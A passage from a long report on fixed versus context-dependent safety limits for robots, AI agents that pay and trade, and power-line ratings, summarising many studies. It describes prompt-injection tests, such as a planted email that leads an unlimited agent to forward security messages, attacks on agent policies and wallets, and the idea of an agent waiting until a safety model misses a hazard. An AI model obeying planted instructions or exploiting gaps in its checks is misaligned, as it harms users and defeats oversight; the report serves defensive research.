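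With the gain range enforced, the agent needed little intelligence to perform well. He and Deng replaced the agent's gain requests with one constant value, which the software adjusted to the nearest permitted value. Performance fell only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Limits inferred from camera images

A distance sensor can detect traffic cones but cannot tell that a line of them closes off an area. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a system called CORE to infer such rules from what a mobile robot's camera records:

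1. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, lists safe and unsafe regions, such as "on the floor" or "around the wet-floor sign".
2. A second model locates these objects in the image, and software marks the regions on a map.
3. A control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe regions.

The researchers tested CORE on 12 tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area, running each task five times. In half the tasks, the driving software steered the robot toward a danger, such as a working forklift. In the others, the route was safe and the robot only had to reach its goal.

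| Source of the rules | Safe tasks completed | Dangers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules that a language model wrote in advance | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The language model that wrote rules in advance had not seen the building, and its rules, such as avoiding "hazard indicators", helped only with obvious dangers. But correct rules supplied in advance worked slightly better than CORE, so a company that knows its building and keeps it unchanged may not need a vision-language model. The test also did not include a strict fixed limit, such as driving very slowly everywhere, so it does not measure how much work CORE would save compared with such a limit.

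On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE completed 86.6% of the safe tasks and avoided 86.6% of the dangers. Most failures came from failing to detect objects or marking them in the wrong place. Only 15 runs included a danger, and CORE failed in two of them. Even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate in such runs could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

The vision-language model's accuracy and delay both matter. On 100 images, the model used in CORE identified the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of cases and the safe ones in 91%, and took 4.1 seconds on average. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds but identified the unsafe regions in only 67% of cases. Another model reasoned for 26.6 seconds and reached 73% for them. Without written reasoning, CORE's model took 2.8 seconds, but its accuracy fell to 77% for unsafe regions and 61% for safe ones.

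In some simulated runs, the model recognised the hazard too late to stop the robot from entering the area. In one, it listed a rubbish bin and a table as obstacles but missed the wet-floor sign. The delay matters more because CORE discards measurements closer than 3 m, where objects block the view, and beyond 7 m, where depth estimates are poor. It can therefore mark a new hazard only within a band 4 m deep. A robot moving at 1 m/s would cross this band in 4 seconds, before the model had finished a typical reading, so the robot would have to drive more slowly.

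Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will avoid unsafe regions if their estimate of the detection rate is correct.

### Limits taken from instructions

People can also supply the context in words. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a language model to convert a sentence such as "move slower around the bed" into an object, a minimum distance and maximum speeds. Camera software locates the object. A filter then simulates possible movements and replaces commands that would break a rule.

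The language model, GPT-4o, produced the correct rule in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Feng and colleagues then tested the whole system in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs for each instruction:

| Instruction | Obeyed | Obeyed and goal reached | Obeyed and goal reached with obstacle avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pass beneath an object | 100% | 92% | 52% |
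| Keep a distance | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Move slowly near an object | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Several rules at once | 93% | 73% | 20% |
| Vague, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 100% | 60% | 0% |

Most errors were needless restrictions. With vague instructions, the robot always obeyed but failed to reach its goal in time in four out of ten runs. For comparison, Feng and colleagues tested an earlier method, which often marked too large an area as forbidden. When the instruction was to avoid an object, this caused 45% of its runs to time out, compared with 5% for the new system.

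Each instruction only adds a rule to the robot's ordinary obstacle avoidance, so misunderstanding one makes the robot no less safe than before, although the person who gave it may now rely on the robot to follow it. The simulation also gave the robot its exact position and noise-free images. The test on a real robot used one instruction, "Don't go under the standing desk", in one office, and the robot obeyed.

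Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, use a much smaller context model for four-legged robots. It takes in the terrain, visible hazards and any instruction, and sets the strictness of a control barrier function:

expected db/dt ≥ −αb + κσ

As before, b measures the remaining safety margin, and σ is the uncertainty about how b will change. The context model chooses α and κ. A higher κ makes the robot more cautious when the uncertainty is large. If an instruction conflicts with physical safety, the software relaxes the margin for the instruction first.

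Zhang and colleagues' context model takes 0.18 milliseconds to run, against about 4 seconds for the one in CORE, because it does not use a language model during operation. They trained it in advance on labelled terrain, instruction templates and hazard areas marked by hand, so it is probably less able to handle hazards outside those categories. They report 3 to 10 times fewer safety violations and 10–15% lower energy use than with other control methods. These figures are for the whole system, which also estimates uncertainty and adjusts its caution as it operates, so they do not measure the effect of the context model alone.

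### How well models recognise physical danger

Tests of whether a model recognizes danger can cover many more situations if they don't use a robot. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, a Google DeepMind study, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned hospital injury reports into written scenarios and computer-generated videos. They also generated images to test whether models follow rules about a robot's physical limits. People supplied the correct answers. The models tested date from September 2025, and newer ones may do better.

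On text, the three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, picked the most likely injury from four options in 92.3% of scenarios on average. Judging how an action would change the danger was harder, and the top score was 74%. Accuracy was also lower on video than on text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Both weaknesses matter for robots, which have to judge their own actions from camera video.

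Timing was another problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when an injury could be prevented was accurate to within half a second in only 56% of videos. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second.

The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to an image. In one example, the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg, and the model has to point to the objects the robot may pick up. The models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 further examples, it broke the rules less often than any other model, so targeted training can reduce these errors.

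In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model could choose the right rules from a fixed list of 93 safety rules for a robot working at a table, such as rules about handling liquids near electronics. They trained the model on 50 scenes and tested it on 150 combinations of new tasks and scenes. It found only 37.5% of the rules that applied, and 40.2% of the rules it selected were relevant. It chose exactly the right set in four cases. Selecting rules by how similar their wording was to the task found only 24.3% of the rules that applied.

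Wu and colleagues also trained larger vision-language models to inspect finished plans. These models correctly judged whether a plan was safe in 90.0% to 97.7% of 390 cases, but even the best one gave a completely correct repair for only 67.1% of the unsafe plans it caught. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the inspectors were larger models and faced a different test. But they suggest that judging one proposed action may be easier than listing every relevant rule beforehand, which favours a check immediately before the action.

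Learning from corrections during use did not steadily improve the plans. In five successive groups of ten scenes, the share of plans that passed the inspector and that people then judged safe and complete was 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50%. With only ten scenes in each group, differences in difficulty could explain the changes.

Suppose 5% of scenes are dangerous, a context model misses 15% of the dangers and wrongly restricts 9% of safe scenes, and the robot always enters a hazard the model misses. These rates roughly match the image test of CORE's model. By the earlier break-even rule, loosening the limit when the model reports no danger is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 115 times the gain. That may be acceptable if the robot could at worst scratch a wall, but not if it could injure someone.

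### Rare failures and realistic conditions

Small trials cannot show that failures are rare. Twenty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A robot arm that inserts a connector every 3.5 seconds could complete these in 29 hours, not counting the time to reset each attempt. A robot that drives through a hospital would take far longer, and researchers could not ethically use patients as the hazard.

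Simulators can run thousands of trials, but every trial has the same modeling errors. He and Deng ran 28,800 attempts in their main comparison, all with a rigid peg and the same contact model, although a real workpiece can bend or crack. CORE's overall success rate fell from 95% in simulation to 86.6% on the real robot, where the camera's depth measurements were noisy and incomplete.

Short trials also miss changes that take weeks, such as dirt building up on a lens or people learning to walk closer to a robot because it has always stopped. Measurements in factories where people work beside robots can capture some of these effects.

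None of these experiments included an agent that tried to exploit its context model's errors. In the CORE tests, the driving software headed for a hazard whether or not the model had detected it. An agent that waited until the model missed a hazard could cause harm much more often than the 6.7% failure rate in simulation suggests.

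## Experiments with agents that spend, trade and call software tools

Experiments with software agents compare fixed and context-dependent limits more directly than the robot tests do. Some assume that an outsider already controls the agent. Limits written for each request let agents do work that a strict fixed rule forbids, and they block misuse that a loose one allows. They protect less well when the request is vague, the situation changes after the check, or small permitted losses add up. In those cases, fixed limits on total spending and losses contained part of the damage.

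### Writing limits for each request

A fixed rule for a general assistant must allow payments in every task or forbid them in every task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested a system called Conseca that avoids this choice. Like the later system Sapien, Conseca uses a language model to write a policy for each request, stating which commands the agent may use and with what values. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed messages only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbade deleting emails. Ordinary code then checked every command against the policy.

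The researchers gave an agent 20 office tasks on a computer with files and email, and ran each task five times under four sets of rules:

| Rules | Average number of tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes to files or emails | 0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

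The strict fixed rule stopped every task because each one required the agent to write something. The loose fixed rule prevented almost as many tasks as Conseca did, but it did not stop the misuse the researchers tested. They had placed an email in the mailbox asking for messages about security problems to be forwarded. Without limits, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

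The experiment used only one planted email, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. The comparison also leaves out a sensible fixed rule between the two extremes. Only two of the 12 tasks that the agent usually completed with Conseca name a recipient other than the user, so a fixed rule that allowed emails only to the user might have done nearly as well. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much weaker model than current ones.

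### Limits that depend on what the agent has read

Conseca writes its policy before the agent opens any data, so it cannot know how much a refund should be. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues developed with both Conseca researchers, solves this by writing rules that refer to data the agent will read later:

1. A language model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It drafts a policy and then corrects it against a checklist.
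2. Code compares each proposed action with the policy and with what the agent has already done and read.
3. If the request refers to an outside list, such as a to-do list on a web page, the policy at first allows the agent only to open that list. The model then writes limits for the tasks on it.
4. If code cannot decide a question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, a language model answers yes or no. Its answer can only narrow what the policy allows.

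In the refund example, the agent must therefore read the transactions before it can pay. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy fixes the recipient as Acme and takes the permitted amount from the invoice. The required order of steps also limits the number of payments, because each payment step in the policy permits only one.

The model may loosen the limit in the first step because an outsider who controls an email or a web page cannot influence that step. The third step is less protected, since anyone who can edit the to-do list can widen the agent's permissions.

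Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four current models on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated email, chat, travel and bank accounts, and Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any sequence of permitted actions would achieve the attacker's goal. The results therefore measure the action limits, not the model's ability to resist manipulation.

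| Test | Tasks lost compared with no limits | Attacks ruled out by a list of permitted tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1 to 5 of 97 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 2 of 80 runs | 22–35% | 62–85% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | Success rate within 4% | 32% | 65% |

A list of permitted tools stops an attack that needs a tool the task does not use. This approach did well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks were of this kind. On Toolathlon, the attacks used the same tools as the task, so the limits had to restrict how the agent used them. The same applies to payments, because an attacker who takes over an agent while it pays an invoice needs only the payment tool.

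A language model also wrote the list of tools for each request, so the experiment compares a coarse context-dependent limit with a finer one, not Sapien with a fixed limit.

Most of the attacks that Sapien still permitted depended on the meaning of text, such as the contents of a file or message. Others exploited a policy that was looser than necessary. In one case, the policy fixed which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who would receive the money. A separate cap on the amount would have limited the loss.

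Sapien also imposed needless restrictions. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", while the database contained "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, the software blocked only 54 actions in 388 runs, but 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked action failed. The blocks mostly stopped the main step of the task, such as changing the amount of a scheduled payment, so the agent had no other way to complete it.

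Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo, and the average task took 66 to 144 seconds instead of 12 to 62. Tasks on Toolathlon took 24% longer. A company can accept this delay when paying an invoice, but not when making a trade that depends on the current price.

Success on AgentDojo may also overstate how well such systems handle other work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five other defences with an older model, GPT-4o. Most kept task success above 50% on AgentDojo, but all five lost much more task success when the agent had to adapt as it worked. *ActGov* found that rules refined on example tasks still blocked every attack when the agent faced unfamiliar kinds of tasks, but were so restrictive that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

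### When the request is vague

Sapien's protection depends on the policy writer reading the request correctly. If the user asks the agent to "handle my inbox", Sapien permits a wide range of actions. If the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob and the user asks for a reply to Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which does not specify a spending limit or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. A policy writer cannot determine the user's spending limit from that request.

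The agent could ask for clarification, but *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely did so when constraints were unclear, and complied with those constraints less well. The checking software therefore needs its own fallback limit. In *MobileGrail* (2026), which studies safeguards for agents that operate phones, this limit is effectively zero for money. A request to "do what Ella tells you" does not authorise a new transfer to Ella, but a request that names the transfer and a maximum amount does. The agent may still take missing details, such as an address, from the messages it reads.

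A language model can also mistranslate a clear request. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined rules that a model wrote directly from descriptions of who may see which records. The model left out the condition in 60% of the rules that depended on who owned a record and 44% of those that depended on a record's status. In a typical error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" admits every nurse. Such a rule runs without an error message, so checking that the code runs does not reveal that it gives access to the wrong people.

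A second model that checks each action can still allow many unauthorised requests. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026), six models acted as checkers and allowed 18% of unauthorised requests on average. The best allowed 2% and the worst 48%, while another model rejected 40% of legitimate requests. In the earlier invoice example, a false-permission rate of 18% would be acceptable if the agent paid 1% of false invoices, but not if it paid 5%. The checkers were also three to five times as likely to accept a nearly correct value as a clearly wrong one. Code that requires an exact match should therefore check account numbers and amounts.

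Users can also check the limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes showing them a readable version to approve, or using approved templates for common tasks. Neither method comes with a guarantee, and a description simple enough for a user may not be precise enough for software to enforce. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared standing rules written by users with approval of each action and with automatic review for each task. The results challenged the researchers' expectation that standing rules would give users stronger control.

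*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that vague requests do not justify broad permissions. OAuth, the usual way to give one program access to an account on another service, grants too much access even when the task is clear. That is a good reason to set limits for each task, but it does not determine a spending limit when the user hasn't given an amount. For payments, the simplest remedy is to require the user to state a maximum, as Visa's purchase instructions do, and to keep an outer cap in case the software misreads the rest of the request.

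### Basing spending authority on each model's record

An agent can also waste money without breaking any limit. *Agent Money Benchmark* gave 12 models 80 tasks each, in which they bought data on small budgets from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Pass rates ranged from 45% to 98.8%. In 110 of the 175 failed runs, the main error was making a duplicate payment or paying more than the seller's list price.

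A spending cap would not have caught many of these errors. In one task, two agents had each spent half of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for the same company filing. One agent paid another $0.001 and failed the task. The other refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010 and passed. A cap of $0.005 per payment would have allowed the duplicate payment and blocked the correct purchase.

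The researchers recommend checking receipts and list prices before each payment, and basing a model's spending authority on its measured performance. Such a limit depends on which model is in use, which the company knows for certain, and stays fixed until the next test. The tests need to cover the risks the model will face. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every task about staying within a budget but only 26.9% of the tasks with adversarial sellers, so a company that looked only at the budget result would have given it too much authority.

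To turn a test result into a limit, suppose that an error loses the whole budget for a task and that the company tolerates an average loss of $10 per task:

budget per task = $10 / error rate

The three best models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.7%. That rate gives a budget of about $270. Kimi K3.1 Pro made such errors in 25% of tasks, which gives a budget of $40. The formula is cautious because most errors in the test wasted only part of the budget. However, larger sums could attract more skilled fraudsters than the simulated sellers, and each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service it used to access the models.

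### When the context changes after the check

A limit can be correct when the software checks an action and wrong when the action takes effect. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, studied this problem for agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. A transaction that looks harmless during the check may execute after a price has moved or a contract's owner has changed its code. Ghosh's software therefore checks the result twice:

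1. It runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and measures how the wallet's balances change.
2. It refuses the transaction if the loss from fees and poor prices could exceed 3% of the value traded plus $25. The calculation allows for prices 0.5% above or below the quoted ones.
3. It attaches conditions to the real transaction, such as the least that the wallet or a payee must receive.
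4. The wallet executes the transaction and checks the conditions in one indivisible step. If a condition fails, it cancels everything.

Ghosh compared this design with two simpler ones in 140 harmful and 120 honest scenarios:

| Check | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of approved contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Context-dependent check before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% |
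| Same check, with conditions enforced at execution | 93.6% | 97.5% |

The context-dependent check allowed more honest work than the fixed list, but on its own it prevented less harm. It missed all 50 scenarios in which conditions changed after the check, while the fixed list missed 40. When conditions were enforced at execution, the attacker gained nothing in all 50. Ghosh designed both the defence and the scenarios, and a different mix of attacks would change the percentages.

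An outdated reading can also make a reviewer overconfident. Ghosh asked a Claude model to review five transactions with a contract whose owner would later change it. The model approved two of them, but it approved all five when it also saw a simulation from before the change. The sample is tiny, but the result illustrates why a reviewer needs to know when a reading expires.

The full design failed in nine scenarios. Each involved a series of trades that lost about 1.8% apiece, which was below the limit for a single transaction. A fixed budget of $5,000 per session limited the total loss. The attacker gained at most $4,760, compared with up to $10,800 without the defence.

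This budget also blocked some honest transactions because ordinary trading costs counted towards it. In five sessions of 40 random honest transactions each, the software refused 17 of the 200, nine of them because of the budget. The budget ran out in three sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Ghosh suggests scaling the budget with trading volume, but an agent that can increase its trading volume could then raise its own limit, so a fixed ceiling would still be necessary.

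The margins allowed for uncertain prices also caused needless restrictions. The software refused three large honest trades that actually cost 2.2% to 2.6%, because they could have cost more than the limit at the worst prices in the permitted range.

The method needs a system that can cancel an action if its result is wrong. A blockchain wallet can do this, but a company usually cannot make a bank transfer conditional on its outcome. The company can at least repeat the check immediately before sending the money.

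### What limits cost a trading agent

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, measured how much legitimate trading a set of limits prevents. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell the same security, in 12-minute simulated sessions. The main limits were:

- One order could be at most twice the market depth, meaning the typical quantity that other traders offered at the best prices.
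- The agent could have open orders at no more than two prices on each side of the market.
- The agent could not trade with itself.
- All open orders on one side could together be at most twice the market depth.

The first and last limits are context-dependent because they rise and fall with market depth, but the software applied them only when the agent submitted an order. If other traders then withdrew, the agent's existing orders could exceed the current limit.

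Together, the limits reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading, the quantity it both bought and sold, by about 15%. The software rejected 89 of its orders. Of these, 63 broke the rule on the number of prices, 16 would have made Sonnet trade with itself, and only 9 exceeded the cap on the total. A rejected order is not always a lost trade, but so few orders exceeded the cap that loosening it would probably recover little of the lost trading. A company that does not record the reason for each rejection may loosen the wrong limit.

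Without limits, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced this to two sessions. Enforced limits reduced it to zero, but this result doesn't measure Sonnet's judgement, because the software rejected every order that would have caused a violation. The reminder also had a drawback. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and adding it reduced Haiku's trading with no detectable benefit.

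A small change to a cap can make it much more restrictive. Nandi and colleagues tested caps on total open orders with simple trading programs. A cap set at twice the market depth hardly affected a program that worked through one large order. When the cap equaled the market depth, that program completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and a large market maker could hardly trade. Neither cap affected a small market maker.

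An agent can trade less without losing value. Another program, a patient market maker, traded 31% less under the looser cap, but its profit did not change detectably and it held a smaller position on average. Counting blocked trades would have made this drop in trading look like the cap's most expensive effect.

### When many agents act at once

Many agents can crash a price even if each stays within its own limit. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models reacted to an unsourced headline about an investigation into a company. The models sold in 77% to 100% of cases, usually all 300 of their shares. The researchers then simulated a market for a share worth $100, with up to 800 agents that followed the measured decisions.

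In every run with 400 agents, a false headline made the price fall by more than 5%. The agents held 120,000 shares in total and sold within about four minutes. Selling 120,000 shares steadily over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. A cap on each agent's position does not limit how fast the agents sell as a group.

Wang and Saxena added three limits, all enforced outside the language model:

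- A position cap of 300 shares, the same as the agents' starting position.
- A loss halt, which stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- An order freeze, which blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast. The trigger is a fall within 60 seconds of more than three standard deviations of the price's change in a calm minute.

The loss halt and the freeze depend on context, but they can only tighten the limits. They use prices from the broker, so a false headline cannot directly change their inputs. The freeze is also very sensitive. With the simulator's random noise of one cent per second, its trigger threshold is at most about 23 cents.

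The table gives the average largest price drop with agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions. The last column covers a crash that other traders started.

| Agents and limits | After a false headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no limits | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, position cap and loss halt | 3.6% | 9.2% |
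| 400 agents, order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, all three limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause is modeled on the one US exchanges use for large stocks. It did not start in any of 300 runs with a false headline, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which the agents' sales also pulled down. The order freeze avoided this problem by comparing the fall with calm conditions.

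With the position cap and loss halt in place, the price still crashed in 6% of runs after a false headline, because agents sold before they had lost any money. Adding the freeze prevented these crashes.

The action taken at a limit matters as much as the limit's value. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss halt with a rule that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because each sale pushed other agents over their own thresholds. Stopping an agent leaves its owner with the shares, but in this market that was usually better. Even when the share's true value fell by 8%, agents without limits left their owners 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than holding the shares would have.

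The limits also interrupted normal trading. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions an average of 0.6 times, and those that followed Gemini's an average of 2.4 times. With all the limits, the Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. The position cap caused much of this reduction because it blocked purchases. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored normal trading and changed the depth of the falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the tighter cap had added almost no protection.

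The risk of a crash depends on how closely the agents' decisions coincide. In the main simulation, every agent made a decision once every four minutes. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%. The limits worked across 15 variations of the market and the agents, although the researchers chose all 15 variations and a real market could behave differently.

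Wang and Saxena also tested a rule that lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. When the rule worked perfectly, the false headline had no effect on the agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the price crashed in 88% of runs. The price did not crash in any run when the loss halt, position cap and order freeze were also in place.

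## Records of physical systems in use: power lines, robots beside people, building cooling

Grid operators, factories and building managers have used fixed limits for decades and have begun to replace some of them with limits that change with measured conditions. On power lines, this lets operators use capacity that the fixed limits left unused, but the records also show that a fixed limit meant for bad conditions is sometimes too loose. Robots beside people get more done when their speed depends on where the people are, though the gain was much smaller in two working factories than in laboratories. In cooling plants, learned controllers have saved energy while working within bounds.

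### Why power lines have limits

Current heats a power line because the metal resists it. As the line warms, it expands and sags, and if it sags too far, current can jump to a tree or the ground. Each line therefore has a rating, the largest current it may carry. If the current is about to exceed the rating, the grid operator reduces the flow by running different power stations.

The rating comes from a heat balance. At the highest temperature the conductor may reach, the heat from the current and the sun must not exceed the heat that escapes:

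I = √((q_c + q_r − q_s)/R)

Here I is the rating. Each metre of line loses heat q_c to the air and q_r by radiation, gains q_s from the sun, and has resistance R.

A static rating assumes bad weather for cooling, typically hot air, strong sun and little wind. Suppose a conductor is allowed to reach 75 °C and its static rating of 1,000 A assumes air at 40 °C. If we ignore sunshine and assume heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the conductor and the air, air at 5 °C doubles the cooling, because the difference grows from 35 to 70 degrees. The line can then carry √2 times the current, or about 1,410 A. At 45 °C it can carry only about 930 A, so the static rating is too high. The cooling effect of wind grows roughly with the square root of its speed, so a wind four times as strong also allows about 40% more current.

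*Flexible Transmission* (2023), a review of ways to use power grids more fully, distinguishes ratings by how much information they use. The main types are:

| Rating | What it depends on | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Worst-case weather assumptions | Rarely or never |
| Seasonal | Assumptions for the season | With the season |
| Ambient-adjusted | Forecast air temperature, and whether it is day or night | Every hour |
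| Dynamic | Local temperature, wind, sunshine and the line's condition | As conditions change |

### Capacity and money gained

Cold and windy weather raises a line's usable capacity by 10% to 40%, according to US Department of Energy research cited in T&D World's *PJM Implements Ambient-Air Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings Under FERC Order 881*. *Flexible Transmission* cites a New York Power Authority study in which dynamic ratings increased capacity by 50% over static ones. An ambient-adjusted rating captures only part of such gains because it assumes fixed wind conditions.

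Extra capacity saves money only when a line would otherwise be full, forcing the operator to run expensive power stations near customers while cheaper ones further away stand idle. The independent market monitor for MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, estimated that customers paid an extra half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024 because MISO lacked temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings, according to a statement on the website of FERC, the federal energy regulator. The estimate does not isolate the cost of ignoring temperature because it also includes the cost of lacking emergency ratings, which allow a higher current for a short time after another line fails.

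### When the ratings are too high

*Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (2025) compares several ratings with what a line could carry. On two days in August, the true rating dropped sharply below the static one. When it dropped again a day later, the static rating, an ordinary neural-network forecast and a statistical method that forecasts a range were all too high. Hot, still weather lowers the true rating and increases demand for air conditioning, so a static rating may be too high when the line is busiest.

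The neural network's average error was close to zero, but nearly half of its errors were overestimates. This is normal for a forecast of the middle of the likely range, and it makes such a forecast unsuitable as a limit. An operator should use the lower end of the range instead. If the true rating falls below that value 5% of the time, the limit is still too high for about 438 hours a year. At 1%, this falls to about 88 hours, but the operator gives up more capacity during the rest of the year.

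The Slovenian grid operator has added such a range to its software. For a line with a static rating of 645 A, *Uncertainty Assessment of Dynamic Thermal Line Rating for Operational Use* (2022) reports that the lower end of the 99% range was below the static rating 5.21% of the time, or 19 days a year. The line's true capacity was not necessarily that low, because the lower end is deliberately pessimistic. But an operator who wanted 99% confidence would have had to keep the load below the static rating during those hours. The actual load always stayed below the predicted capacity, so this error never endangered the line.

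Wind is the hardest part of the forecast. In the Slovenian data, measured wind averaged about 1 m/s stronger than forecast, which made the ratings more cautious than necessary. The forecast can still overestimate the wind in a single hour. *Robust Corrective Control Measures in Power Systems with Dynamic Line Rating* (2014) found that errors shrink as the forecast period gets shorter, which favours frequent updates. It also had to assume that one weather station represented the whole line. A real line may pass through a sheltered valley where the air hardly moves, and its hottest section limits the current it can carry.

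### Order 881 and its fallback

In the United States, FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881, requires transmission providers to use ambient-adjusted ratings for decisions up to ten days ahead and seasonal ratings for longer-term decisions.

If an hourly rating is unavailable, the order sets the seasonal rating as the fallback limit. A fallback of zero would be dangerous here because switching off a line shifts its power onto other lines and can overload them. But on a day hotter than the seasonal rating assumes, losing the temperature data would raise the limit. Operators can avoid this by keeping the last hourly rating when it is lower than the seasonal one, at least until the weather cools.

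PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, has used the new ratings since 4 March 2026. Its ratings already varied with temperature before the order. T&D World reports that they now change every hour according to temperature forecasts for 47 regions. Line owners supply lookup tables for the new system. Before the switch, Le (2026) told them in a status report, *FERC-881*, to maintain the old tables as well. With a lookup table, engineers can check every possible limit in advance, and the software only has to find the right row.

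Other regions are slower. Burns & McDonnell, an engineering firm, lists deadlines of April 2026 for New York, September 2026 for the SPP grid in the central states, and December 2026 for California and New England. MISO's deadline was originally July 2025 and is now the end of 2028. RTO Insider reports a 17-month delay for New England. California's grid operator could already receive hourly ratings when FERC granted its extension in April 2025, but it wanted to coordinate the software changes with two market projects. Every program that uses a varying limit has to receive it, so the formula may be the easiest part to introduce.

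### Two safety modes for robots

Robots that work beside people can use either of two main safety modes. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision should not injure anyone, and it can work as a fixed speed limit without a sensor that tracks people. Speed and separation monitoring is a context-dependent limit that measures the distance to the person and stops the robot before contact.

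The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out both modes in 2016. The main robot standard, ISO 10218, had listed them only briefly in 2011, but its 2025 edition includes detailed requirements. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, companies that install robots for power and force limiting must now measure contact forces and pressures. For speed and separation monitoring, the manual must state the stopping distances and the number of people. The standard also requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, which matters if an AI agent has access to the robot's software.

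For a person standing still, Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, write the two limits in simplified form:

Power and force limiting: v ≤ (F/√k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Speed and separation monitoring: v ≤ d/T

F is the largest permitted contact force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. d is the distance, and T is the time the robot needs to stop. If the robot could trap the person against something, m_H is infinite in the formula, which lowers the limit.

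Lucci and colleagues propose adding the two limits together. The robot may then approach faster than either mode allows, as long as it can slow to the contact-safe speed before it touches the person. For their example of an upper arm, with a 14 kg robot and a stopping time of half a second, the formulas give these speeds in metres per second:

| Distance | Force limiting | Distance monitoring | Combined |
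|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 m | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 m | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 m | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Force limiting therefore lets the robot move faster than distance monitoring does when it is very close to the person, but not when it is further away. Under the combined limit, the robot needs a reliable distance reading to move faster than 0.23 m/s. If the sensor misses the person, the robot can hit them at more than the safe contact speed.

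### How much faster robots work

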